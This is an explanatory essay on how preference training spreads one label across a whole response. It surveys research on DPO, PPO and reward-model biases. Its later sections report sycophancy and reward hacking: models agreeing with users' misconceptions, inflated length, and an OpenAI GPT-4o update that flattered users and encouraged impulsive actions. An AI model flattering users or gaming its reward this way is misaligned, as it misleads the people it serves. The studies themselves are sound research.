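Palandye and colleagues say in their summary that step rewards improved the validity of the reasoning, but rewarding steps alone produced the least valid reasoning in the table. Those solutions were also much too long and often contradicted themselves. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so 22 and 40 per cent are 10 and 18 solutions. Still, a solution can match the reference calculations and be poorly reasoned, and a small weight on the final answer may have kept the model from padding its solutions.

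### Essays and advice

The first-error rule makes little sense for advice. If the ten-day claim came first in response A, the rule would reject the three good tips after it, although the claim doesn't affect them.

The product rule also needs a way to reward completeness. Suppose a reward model gives each sound tip about rice a 0.95 chance of being correct and the ten-day claim 0.05. A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.90, which is reasonable for a reader who cares most about safety. But a response with ten sound tips would score only 0.60, because every extra statement lowers the product. A math solution has to reach an answer, which stops a model from saying too little, but advice has no such requirement unless a rubric or an annotator supplies one.

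Automatic step labels are also harder to obtain for essays, because an essay has no correct answer for its continuations to reach. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with software agents, since it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. The paper solves this for programs by checking each operation against its declared inputs and outputs, but that method doesn't work for paragraphs.

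A developer might hope to infer the quality of each part from preference labels, as Fan and colleagues inferred step labels from verdicts. Their analysis shows why this is harder for advice. The information that the model's written reasoning must contain about the steps is at least

difficulty of the verdict − errors in the verdict − uncertainty about the outcome once the steps are known

The last term is small in mathematics, because someone who knows which steps are right can nearly always tell whether the answer is right. It is large for mixed responses. If annotators agree about every part of the rice responses but split 60–40 over the winner, knowing the parts still leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the label, out of a possible 1. A model could then predict labels as well as possible and still contain almost no information about the parts. When Fan and colleagues moved from mathematics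 to software agents, where success depends less directly on individual steps, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

Uesato and colleagues give another reason for caution. Optimizing for right answers in mathematics tends to improve the reasoning too, because faulty steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other areas, bad behaviour can lead to better ratings, as when a model manipulates its users into saying they are satisfied. Judging the parts separately is most useful in those cases.

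Whole-response labels are easier to learn from for advice than for proofs in one respect, because the same tip, such as putting rice in the fridge, appears in many responses alongside different good and bad parts. If annotators add up the value of the parts, a learner that recognises the tip in different wordings can estimate its value from these labels, much as Jia and colleagues' learner does. A bad tip also affects the label directly, rather than through dozens of later steps, provided that the annotator reads it. This way of estimating value stops working if annotators judge a response by its worst part, because a good tip then has no effect on the label whenever the response contains something worse.

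Some advice does contain chains of reasoning. A response might work out how long the rice has been at room temperature, conclude that it is unsafe and tell the user to throw it away. An error in the first step undermines the other two, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. The probability that an unrelated tip about reheating is correct doesn't belong in that product.

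## How training spreads one label over a whole response

Responses like the two about rice rarely come with a label for each sentence, so training has to spread one judgement across all the parts of both responses. The standard loss pushes the probability of every part of a response in the same direction, whether that part is good or bad.

### The push on each part

Suppose a reward model gives each part a score s and adds the scores up:

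r(A) = s(cool quickly) + s(refrigerate) + s(reheat) + s(ten days)

Write p for the probability the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, which is sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is −log p. Its gradient, or how fast the loss changes as the score of one part rises, is

−(1 − p) for any part of the chosen response

+(1 − p) for any part of the rejected response

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so the score of every part of the chosen response rises by the same amount, and the score of every part of the rejected response falls by that amount. The formula doesn't include how much the annotator valued each part.

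If all the scores start at zero, p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, a label for A raises the score of each of A's four parts to 0.5, including the ten-day claim, and lowers the scores of B's two parts to −0.5, although both are sound. A now scores 2 and B scores −1, so the model gives A a 95 per cent chance of winning. A second pass over the same pair would change each part's score by only 0.05. The model now predicts the label well, but it hasn't learned which parts led to that label.

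Training doesn't make a part that appears in both responses more or less likely, because the increase from the preferred response and the decrease from the rejected one cancel. If the model treats A's and B's advice about refrigeration as the same, this pair gives it no information about refrigeration.

Other combining rules spread the push differently. If the model averages the parts, each part's push is divided by the number of parts in its response. Under the worst-part rule, the whole push goes to the lowest-scoring part of each response. If the model already scores the ten-day claim lowest in A, a label for B lowers that claim's score and leaves the scores of A's good tips unchanged, as a developer would want. But a label for A then raises only the claim's score within that response.

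Real reward models are neural networks, and their scores are not simple sums over sentences. Training changes how the network scores whatever features of the text it can detect, such as length, tone or the presence of a precise figure. The size of the update still scales with 1 − p, and a feature's contribution to the score still rises or falls depending on which response has more of it.

### What many labels add up to

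One label can't separate the error in response A from the good advice, but thousands of labels on different pairs often can. Suppose a feature is either present (1) or absent (0) in each response. Each pair pushes the feature's weight by

(1 − p) × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected)

At the start of training p is 0.5 for every pair, so the average push is

0.5 × (rate in chosen responses − rate in rejected responses)

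An error might appear in 30 per cent of chosen responses and 40 per cent of rejected ones. Among 1,000 pairs, 300 chosen responses push its weight up and 400 rejected ones push it down, for an average of −0.05 per response. Training therefore makes the error less likely overall, even though 300 labels favoured a response that contained it.

The number of labels needed depends on how common the error is. If it occurs independently in the two responses, at rates of 30 and 40 per cent, about 180 pairs are enough to put the difference between the rates two standard errors from zero. At rates of 0.3 and 0.4 per cent, it takes about 28,000 pairs, which is most of a dataset the size of HelpSteer3.

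Now reverse the rates, so that the error appears in 40 per cent of chosen responses and 30 per cent of rejected ones. The average push is +0.05, and training starts by rewarding the error. This can happen even if every annotator dislikes the error, because detailed responses make more claims and so contain more mistakes, and annotators also like detail. Here is an invented set of 1,000 pairs with these rates:

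| Type of pair | Number | Response with the error wins |
|---|---|---|
| Error is in the more detailed response | 500 | 360 (72%) |
| Equally detailed, one has the error | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Equally detailed, neither has the error | 300 | – |

The first update raises the weight of the error by 0.05 and the weight of detail by 0.11. As both weights grow, the model gives detailed responses a higher chance of winning, so their wins change the weights less. Once the model gives a detailed response with the error about a 60 per cent chance of beating a brief response without the error, the 200 equally detailed pairs have more influence on the error's weight, and it begins to fall. If training continues until the weights settle, detail ends at +2.33 and the error at −1.39.

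Without those 200 pairs, the error would always come with extra detail, and the labels would determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.94. If both weights started at zero, training would set each to 0.47. More labels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two weights, because that requires pairs in which the error and the detail vary independently.

Even with such pairs, annotators have to notice the error and the model has to be able to detect it. A network that can't distinguish a safe storage time from a dangerous one has no separate feature for the mistake, so it can only attach a weight to something broader, such as giving a figure in days. Training also has to run long enough for the weight to change direction.

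### Which differences models pick up

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, studied how the differences within pairs relate to what a model learns from DPO. They had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 training pairs, and then between a model's responses before and after training. In the setting they examined most closely, the two sets of differences had similar distributions, so the model mostly learned the differences that were common in the training pairs.

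Across the datasets, only 36 to 45 per cent of the prominent differences were ones a developer would want, such as the chosen response being more truthful. The rest either involved things like tone and writing style or favoured the wrong response.

The problem was clearest when all the chosen responses came from one source and all the rejected ones from another. In one case, a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and used more emojis. Llama 2 learned to use more emojis too. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model, fell from 10.4 to 9.0 per cent, though its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly. In another case, people wrote the chosen solutions to school mathematics problems and Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. The human solutions contained more digits. After training, the model wrote repetitive, nonsensical calculations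 full of digits, and its accuracy fell from 23.9 to 18.2 per cent.

Huang and Goyal propose choosing pairs by the gap in quality between the two responses, as scored by a reward model, divided by how much the responses differ in total. This ratio correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in a model's length-adjusted win rate, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone. Llama 2 reached a win rate of 22.4 per cent when they chose pairs by the ratio, but 14.8 per cent when they chose the most similar pairs and ignored quality.

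### From one score to every word

Reinforcement learning has to divide the credit a second time because the reward model scores only the finished response, which the language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). The training algorithm does this by giving each token an advantage, a number that determines how strongly to reinforce it.

The simplest method subtracts a baseline from the final score and assigns the result to every token. GRPO does this, using a group's average score as the baseline. If A scores 3 and the average is 2, every token in A gets a positive advantage, including the "ten" in "ten days".

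PPO usually also trains a value function, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. Suppose that this network expects a score of 2 before the response begins and revises its prediction after each part of A:

| Part of A | Expected score before it | Final score minus expectation | Change in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the rice quickly | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Refrigerate it in a shallow container | 3 | 0 | +1 |
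| Reheat it until steaming | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| It keeps for ten days | 5 | −2 | −2 |

In the third column, the tip about reheating gets a penalty for a mistake that came after it. This averages out over many responses, because the same tip also appears before better endings. In the last column, the penalty falls on the mistake itself without averaging over many responses, but this depends on accurate predictions at every point. PPO typically blends the two methods.

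*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that value functions in practice are often too inaccurate to separate the tokens this way. If their predictions are small compared with the final score, nearly all the tokens in a response get advantages with the same sign.

Even a perfect value function only predicts the reward model's score. If the reward model learned from its labels to score precise storage times highly, the value function will credit the ten-day claim too.

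The score that DPO implies for a response is exactly a sum. The log probability of a response is the total of the log probabilities of its tokens, so, leaving out the term that cancels between two responses,

r(response) = sum over tokens of β log( π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) )

The derivation for parts therefore applies to tokens. Each token of the chosen response gets a push of β × (1 − p) on its log probability, and each token of the rejected response gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

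The same push affects some tokens more than others. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the push on a token's raw score is also proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If the model gave "ten" a 10 per cent chance and the following "days" a 90 per cent chance, a label for A pushes the raw score of "ten" nine times as hard as that of "days". Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, whether they are right or wrong.

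### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall even when both probabilities do. Suppose training halves the chosen response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a tenth of its starting value. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62. If the chosen response's probability had doubled and the rejected one's had halved, the loss would have dropped only to 0.63.

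Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero and cites eleven papers that report it. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, especially when the two responses are similar.

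A rough calculation shows why similarity matters. Let g(c) be the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make the chosen response more likely, and g(r) the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g(c) − g(r), which changes the log probabilities in proportion to

chosen: g(c) · g(c) − g(c) · g(r)

rejected: g(c) · g(r) − g(r) · g(r)

Suppose g(c) · g(c) is 4 and g(r) · g(r) is 9. If the responses have nothing in common, g(c) · g(r) is about 0, so the chosen response's log-probability rises by 4 and the rejected one's falls by 9. If they are similar and g(c) · g(r) is 5, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 4. The gap still widens by 3, so the loss decreases.

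Suppose both responses give A's three good tips, but one ends with "It keeps for one day" and the other with "It keeps for ten days". A person can easily compare the two, and the comparison isolates the error. In DPO, the pushes on everything before "one" and "ten" cancel exactly, but lowering the probability of the rest of the wrong sentence can also lower that of the rest of the right one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that if the two responses lose probability overall, it moves to responses outside the training data. One of those might claim that rice keeps for two weeks.

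Training on other pairs can add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses with a similar meaning, and lowered the probability of the rejected one. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected similar responses in others, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. For example, a label against A could lower the probability of advice to cool rice quickly in a response that won a different comparison.

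One way to reduce displacement is to remove the pairs that cause it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a score that Razin and colleagues developed to measure how similar two responses are in the model's internal representation. Removing the pairs flagged by this score could reduce displacement more effectively than adding a term that trains the model to imitate good responses.

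The drawback is that nearly identical pairs can be the most informative about a single part of a response. CH-Wang and colleagues, whose successive edits produced such pairs, kept them and changed the loss instead.

### What the chosen response teaches

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where DPO would end up if it minimised its loss completely. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, then

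π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( frequency of y among chosen / frequency of y among rejected )^(1/β)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one with an error and one without, and the one with the error makes up 40 per cent of the chosen responses and 30 per cent of the rejected ones. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of writing the error by 83, so a model that made the error 35 per cent of the time would come to make it 98 per cent of the time. Real training normally stops long before this point, but a small difference in rates can still have a large effect.

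Pan and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the chosen response or the rejected one matters more. They used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five levels of quality and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. When the rejected responses came from the worst level, raising the chosen responses from the second-lowest level to the highest increased the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. When the chosen responses came from the best level, raising the rejected responses from the worst level to the second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5 to 33.6 per cent.

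The best chosen responses also beat their rejected counterparts by a wider quality gap, so the team tried to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

If the model mainly learns to resemble the chosen responses, it will learn their errors too. Correcting the ten-day claim in a winning response would then help more than pairing that response with a worse one. But a reward model judged quality in these experiments, so any error it missed would have counted as good writing.

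Pan and colleagues also found that imitating the best responses (35.8 per cent) worked almost as well as DPO with those responses as winners and the model's own current output as losers (37.6 per cent). Imitation alone did not help CH-Wang and colleagues' model, perhaps because it had written the rewrites itself and had little to learn from them, whereas Pan and colleagues' best responses were probably well above their model's usual standard.

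Sometimes the chosen response is good only at the start. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14, and nothing else. Both responses correctly answer 13 (film) and add a short explanation. The rejected response stops there, but the chosen one goes on to invent more problems and answer them, sometimes wrongly. Because the two responses begin with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of the correct answer cancel, and training on an ordinary label mainly rewards the unwanted continuation.

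RE-PO, their method, estimates how likely each label is to be correct:

confidence = p × η / ( p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η) )

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded winner and η is the estimated reliability of the annotator. The confidence for this label was 0.037. If η was 0.9, its starting value, then p was only 0.4 per cent. The method then trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite, weighted by confidence, so it almost reverses this label. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent.

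Reversing the label works well here because the good part is in both responses. If RE-PO reversed a label for A on the rice pair, it would lower the probability of the three good tips along with the ten-day claim, because it changes the weight of the whole pair. RE-PO also treats disagreement with the model as a sign of error, so an annotator who consistently judges responses by their worst part could get a low reliability score if most others add the parts up.

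*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate judgement for each quality instead of reducing them all to one winner. For each quality, the candidate responses get shares of preference that add up to 1. The training target is a weighted mixture of these shares, and training pushes each response in proportion to its target share minus the share the model currently gives it.

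Suppose A gets a share of 0.8 for detail and 0.05 for accuracy. With equal weights, its target is 0.425. If the model starts at 0.5, the push on A is −0.075, compared with −0.5 for an ordinary label favouring B. A mixed response therefore gets a smaller push, but the push still applies to every token, so the good tips become less likely along with the error.

The method's average accuracy across six benchmarks was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO's for all four models tested. Mixing qualities may account for less than half of this gain. On the smallest Llama model, DPO scored 43.7 per cent, training on helpfulness alone scored 45.6, and training on the mixture scored 46.2.

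### Inferring rewards for the parts

Other researchers try to work out from ordinary preference labels what each part of a response is worth. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model that scores short segments of text. It has three main steps:

1. A language model reads each response and measures how uncertain it is about every next token. A new segment starts wherever the uncertainty passes a set threshold, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next one.
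2. The reward model scores each segment, and the average becomes the score of the response. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss on these averages, with only whole-response labels.
3. PPO then trains the language model on the segment rewards, dividing each one equally among the segment's tokens.

For any one label, the loss still pushes all the segments of a response in the same direction. The method relies on segments recurring alongside different segments across a large collection of public preference data.

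Yin and colleagues compared segments with other units. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for three starting models:

| Unit that gets a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6 | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |

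Rewarding segments worked best with every model, but the result depends heavily on how the rewards are scaled. The team adjusted each reward for its position in the response, because rewards typically differ between the beginning and the end. Without any such scaling, Phi-3-mini's win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 per cent, barely above the starting model's. The scaling made a bigger difference than the choice between segments and whole responses.

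When Yin and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to score the segments instead, the win rate dropped to 14.4 per cent, below the untrained model's. A model that has learned to compare finished responses may give meaningless scores to unfinished ones.

S2T-RLHF, a method from Chen and colleagues, divides an existing reward model's score for each response among the response's sentences. It deletes single words from a sentence and records how the score of the whole response changes. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence, then applies a formula from bargaining theory to give every sentence a share of the total. A small network divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

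The shares are never negative, so they can only change the size of a token's advantage, not its sign. If A scores above the baseline, the ten-day claim might get less credit than the tips, but it can't get a penalty. If A scores below the baseline, the tips can't get any credit. Yin and colleagues' segment rewards don't have this restriction.

Chen and colleagues aim mainly for stable training. They argue that whole-response labels are too noisy for assigning credit very precisely, and report that methods that assign rewards only to individual tokens can collapse at high learning rates. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5 per cent. It beat a version that used only sentence shares by a similar margin, 54.5 to 35.4 per cent. Dividing the reward among sentences may therefore have done little on its own to improve the final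 responses, even if it made training steadier.

### Checking inferred rewards against human marks

Yin and colleagues judge their method mainly by the quality of the trained model's responses, while Chen and colleagues' main results concern the stability of training. Both are only indirect evidence that the rewards went to the right parts, since more frequent rewards can also make reinforcement learning easier. In two sample texts that Yin and colleagues show, their model gave higher rewards to key phrases and low ones to repeated sentences, while a token-level model sometimes rewarded only some of the letters in a word. These examples are encouraging, but repetition is much easier to detect than a false storage time.

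Datasets with span labels, such as Wu and colleagues', would allow a more direct test. A researcher could check how often a marked sentence gets a lower inferred reward than the unmarked sentences in the same response. For response A, the reward model should give the ten-day claim the lowest reward of the four parts, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The test should include errors in detailed responses that won their comparisons, because whole-response labels are most likely to reward those errors. Annotators miss many errors, so some of the reward model's apparent mistakes would be low rewards for errors that the annotators didn't mark.

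The closest comparison described so far is from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues' reward model, trained on outcomes, mostly matched human labels of individual steps. Such a match is less likely for advice, because a response that gives a wrong storage time can still be preferred.

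## Habits that models pick up from whole-response labels

Because a label counts in favor of everything in the winning response, a reward model may learn to score responses highly for their length, even when annotators chose them for their fuller advice. The first examples of this problem that researchers studied were length and flattery.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models using PPO and three kinds of preference data. The labels came from people for general questions, from website votes for technical questions, and from an automatic procedure for conversations. In all three settings, training made responses longer and raised their reward model scores.

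To see how much of the gain came from length, the team grouped responses of similar length and compared each group's scores before and after training. If responses had improved in other ways, scores would have risen within the groups.

The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

The win rates below compare each trained model with its starting model:

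| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. But the models trained on it must have learned more than to write longer responses. On general questions, their responses averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons. The longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description instead.

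Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. Some of the extra length may also have been useful, because a response that covers more points is usually longer.

### Flattery

Suppose a user writes, "I always keep rice for ten days. That's fine, isn't it?" A response that says yes is sycophantic, meaning it seeks the user's approval at the expense of a good answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in preference data, a reward model and five chatbots.

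"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used a regression to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

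The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, with 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. In 95 per cent of cases, the model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

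A preference for detail, rather than for flattery, could explain much of the 95 per cent figure. Each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 candidates according to a related reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, although only the agreeing responses were selected from many candidates.

All five chatbots, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

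It is less clear that preference labels caused this. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. It became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during that training, but another model repeated them less often when the same reward model picked the best of up to 32 of its responses. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are one cause among several.

### Tests that change one feature

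Long responses often contain more advice, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't show which of the two the reward model has learned to score highly. A controlled test would add padding to response B without adding advice. If the padded version scores higher, the padding must be the reason. People can then compare the same two versions to see whether they prefer the padded version. If they don't, the reward model has learned to reward a feature that accompanied good responses without making them good.

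Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way. A language model rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that both would have the side effects of rewriting. They tested four open reward models on 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

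The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4 per cent of the time. People liked jargon less when it was the only difference between two responses, but the reward models chose it far more often than people did, which looks like a learned habit.

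With lists, by contrast, the reward models seem to have learned a preference that people really have. In the training data, when only one response had a list, that response won 65.5 per cent of the time. In the controlled test, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only 12.6 per cent of pairs.

The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50 per cent, so the reward models were poor at predicting when people would choose flattery. Three commercial models acting as judges chose flattery about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. This matters because AI judges now supply many of the labels used in training.

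The disagreement figures are probably too high. People could call a pair a tie, but Bharadwaj and colleagues counted anything other than a majority for the edited version as a vote against it. So a pair counted as a disagreement if people saw no difference and the reward model scored the edited version slightly higher.

### Newer reward models

The preference for length has weakened or reversed in some newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model and four recent ones on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong solution with a correct one that was either concise or padded. The older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to reject a correct solution if it was padded, perhaps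 because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models penalised longer mathematical answers.

Flattery has persisted. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues took questions it could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt:

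| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

Every figure in the last column should be 100 per cent, because the model had already chosen the right answer without help. The older model abandoned that answer 40 per cent of the time even when the user endorsed it, so much of its apparent flattery may be instability. The AllenAI model almost never abandoned a right answer that the user endorsed, so its 58 per cent is clearer evidence that it defers to the user.

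The reward models also penalised uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began by admitting doubt. This resembles the crowdworkers' tendency to miss errors in confident text.

These results come from open reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. They may not apply to the private ones used to train commercial chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

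On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version four days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

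For example, suppose a flattering response scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on user ratings. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, its total is −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, its total is +0.2, so training encourages it, although neither score has changed.

The accounts show that OpenAI used the ratings in training and had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI launched the update because most evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

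OpenAI didn't establish how much the ratings contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

Like a preference label, a thumbs-up applies to the whole response and gives no reason, but the user rates one response instead of comparing two. A thumbs-up may favour flattery more than an annotator's label does, because the user rating the response is the one being flattered.

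OpenAI traced a later habit more precisely. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score responses that mentioned the creatures higher than other responses to the same task. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and training on some of the models' own responses reinforced it. The reward was for style and did not come directly from human labels, but like those labels, it scored whole responses and credited an incidental word.

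### How much comes from people's preferences

More detailed labels won't remove flattery if people really prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship they had asked about. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people preferred texts containing words that trained models overuse. The paper suggests that evaluators who skim may treat such words as a sign of quality.

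Agreement with the user is often appropriate, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In the last two columns, a positive margin means that the winner agreed more often than it agreed less:

| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral claims |
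|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak. But if we leave out the equal pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets, and training can amplify a difference of that size.

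All three datasets record which response a person chose, but their results differ greatly, so the label format can't fully explain them. The format still makes the problem worse. When a response is chosen because it confirms a true claim, the label doesn't record that the truth mattered, and a reward model that can't check the claim may learn to reward agreement in general.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, so people may have chosen warmth more than agreement. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even in a response that goes on to disagree.

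Some flattery also comes from earlier training. In 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* found that training models to follow instructions made them more likely to repeat users' opinions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure flattery in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, every flattery score was at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when Olmo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent in a final stage that used automatic checks as the reward.

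This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main stage at which these models become sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of human labels, because two of the three models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, learned from pairs labelled by model size instead of human judgement. Supervised fine-tuning examples can also come from models already trained on preferences, and a habit can spread that way, as OpenAI's goblins show.

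### Remedies

The simplest remedy for excessive length is to penalise it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. This may be because leaving out expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten a response.

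A correction can also appear to work when it doesn't. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one habit without strengthening another.

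Developers can instead balance the training data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this for general questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On the conversation data, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

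Fein and colleagues found the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of padded and concise answers, then removed that component before the model calculated a score. When the corrected reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The method failed on flattery because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

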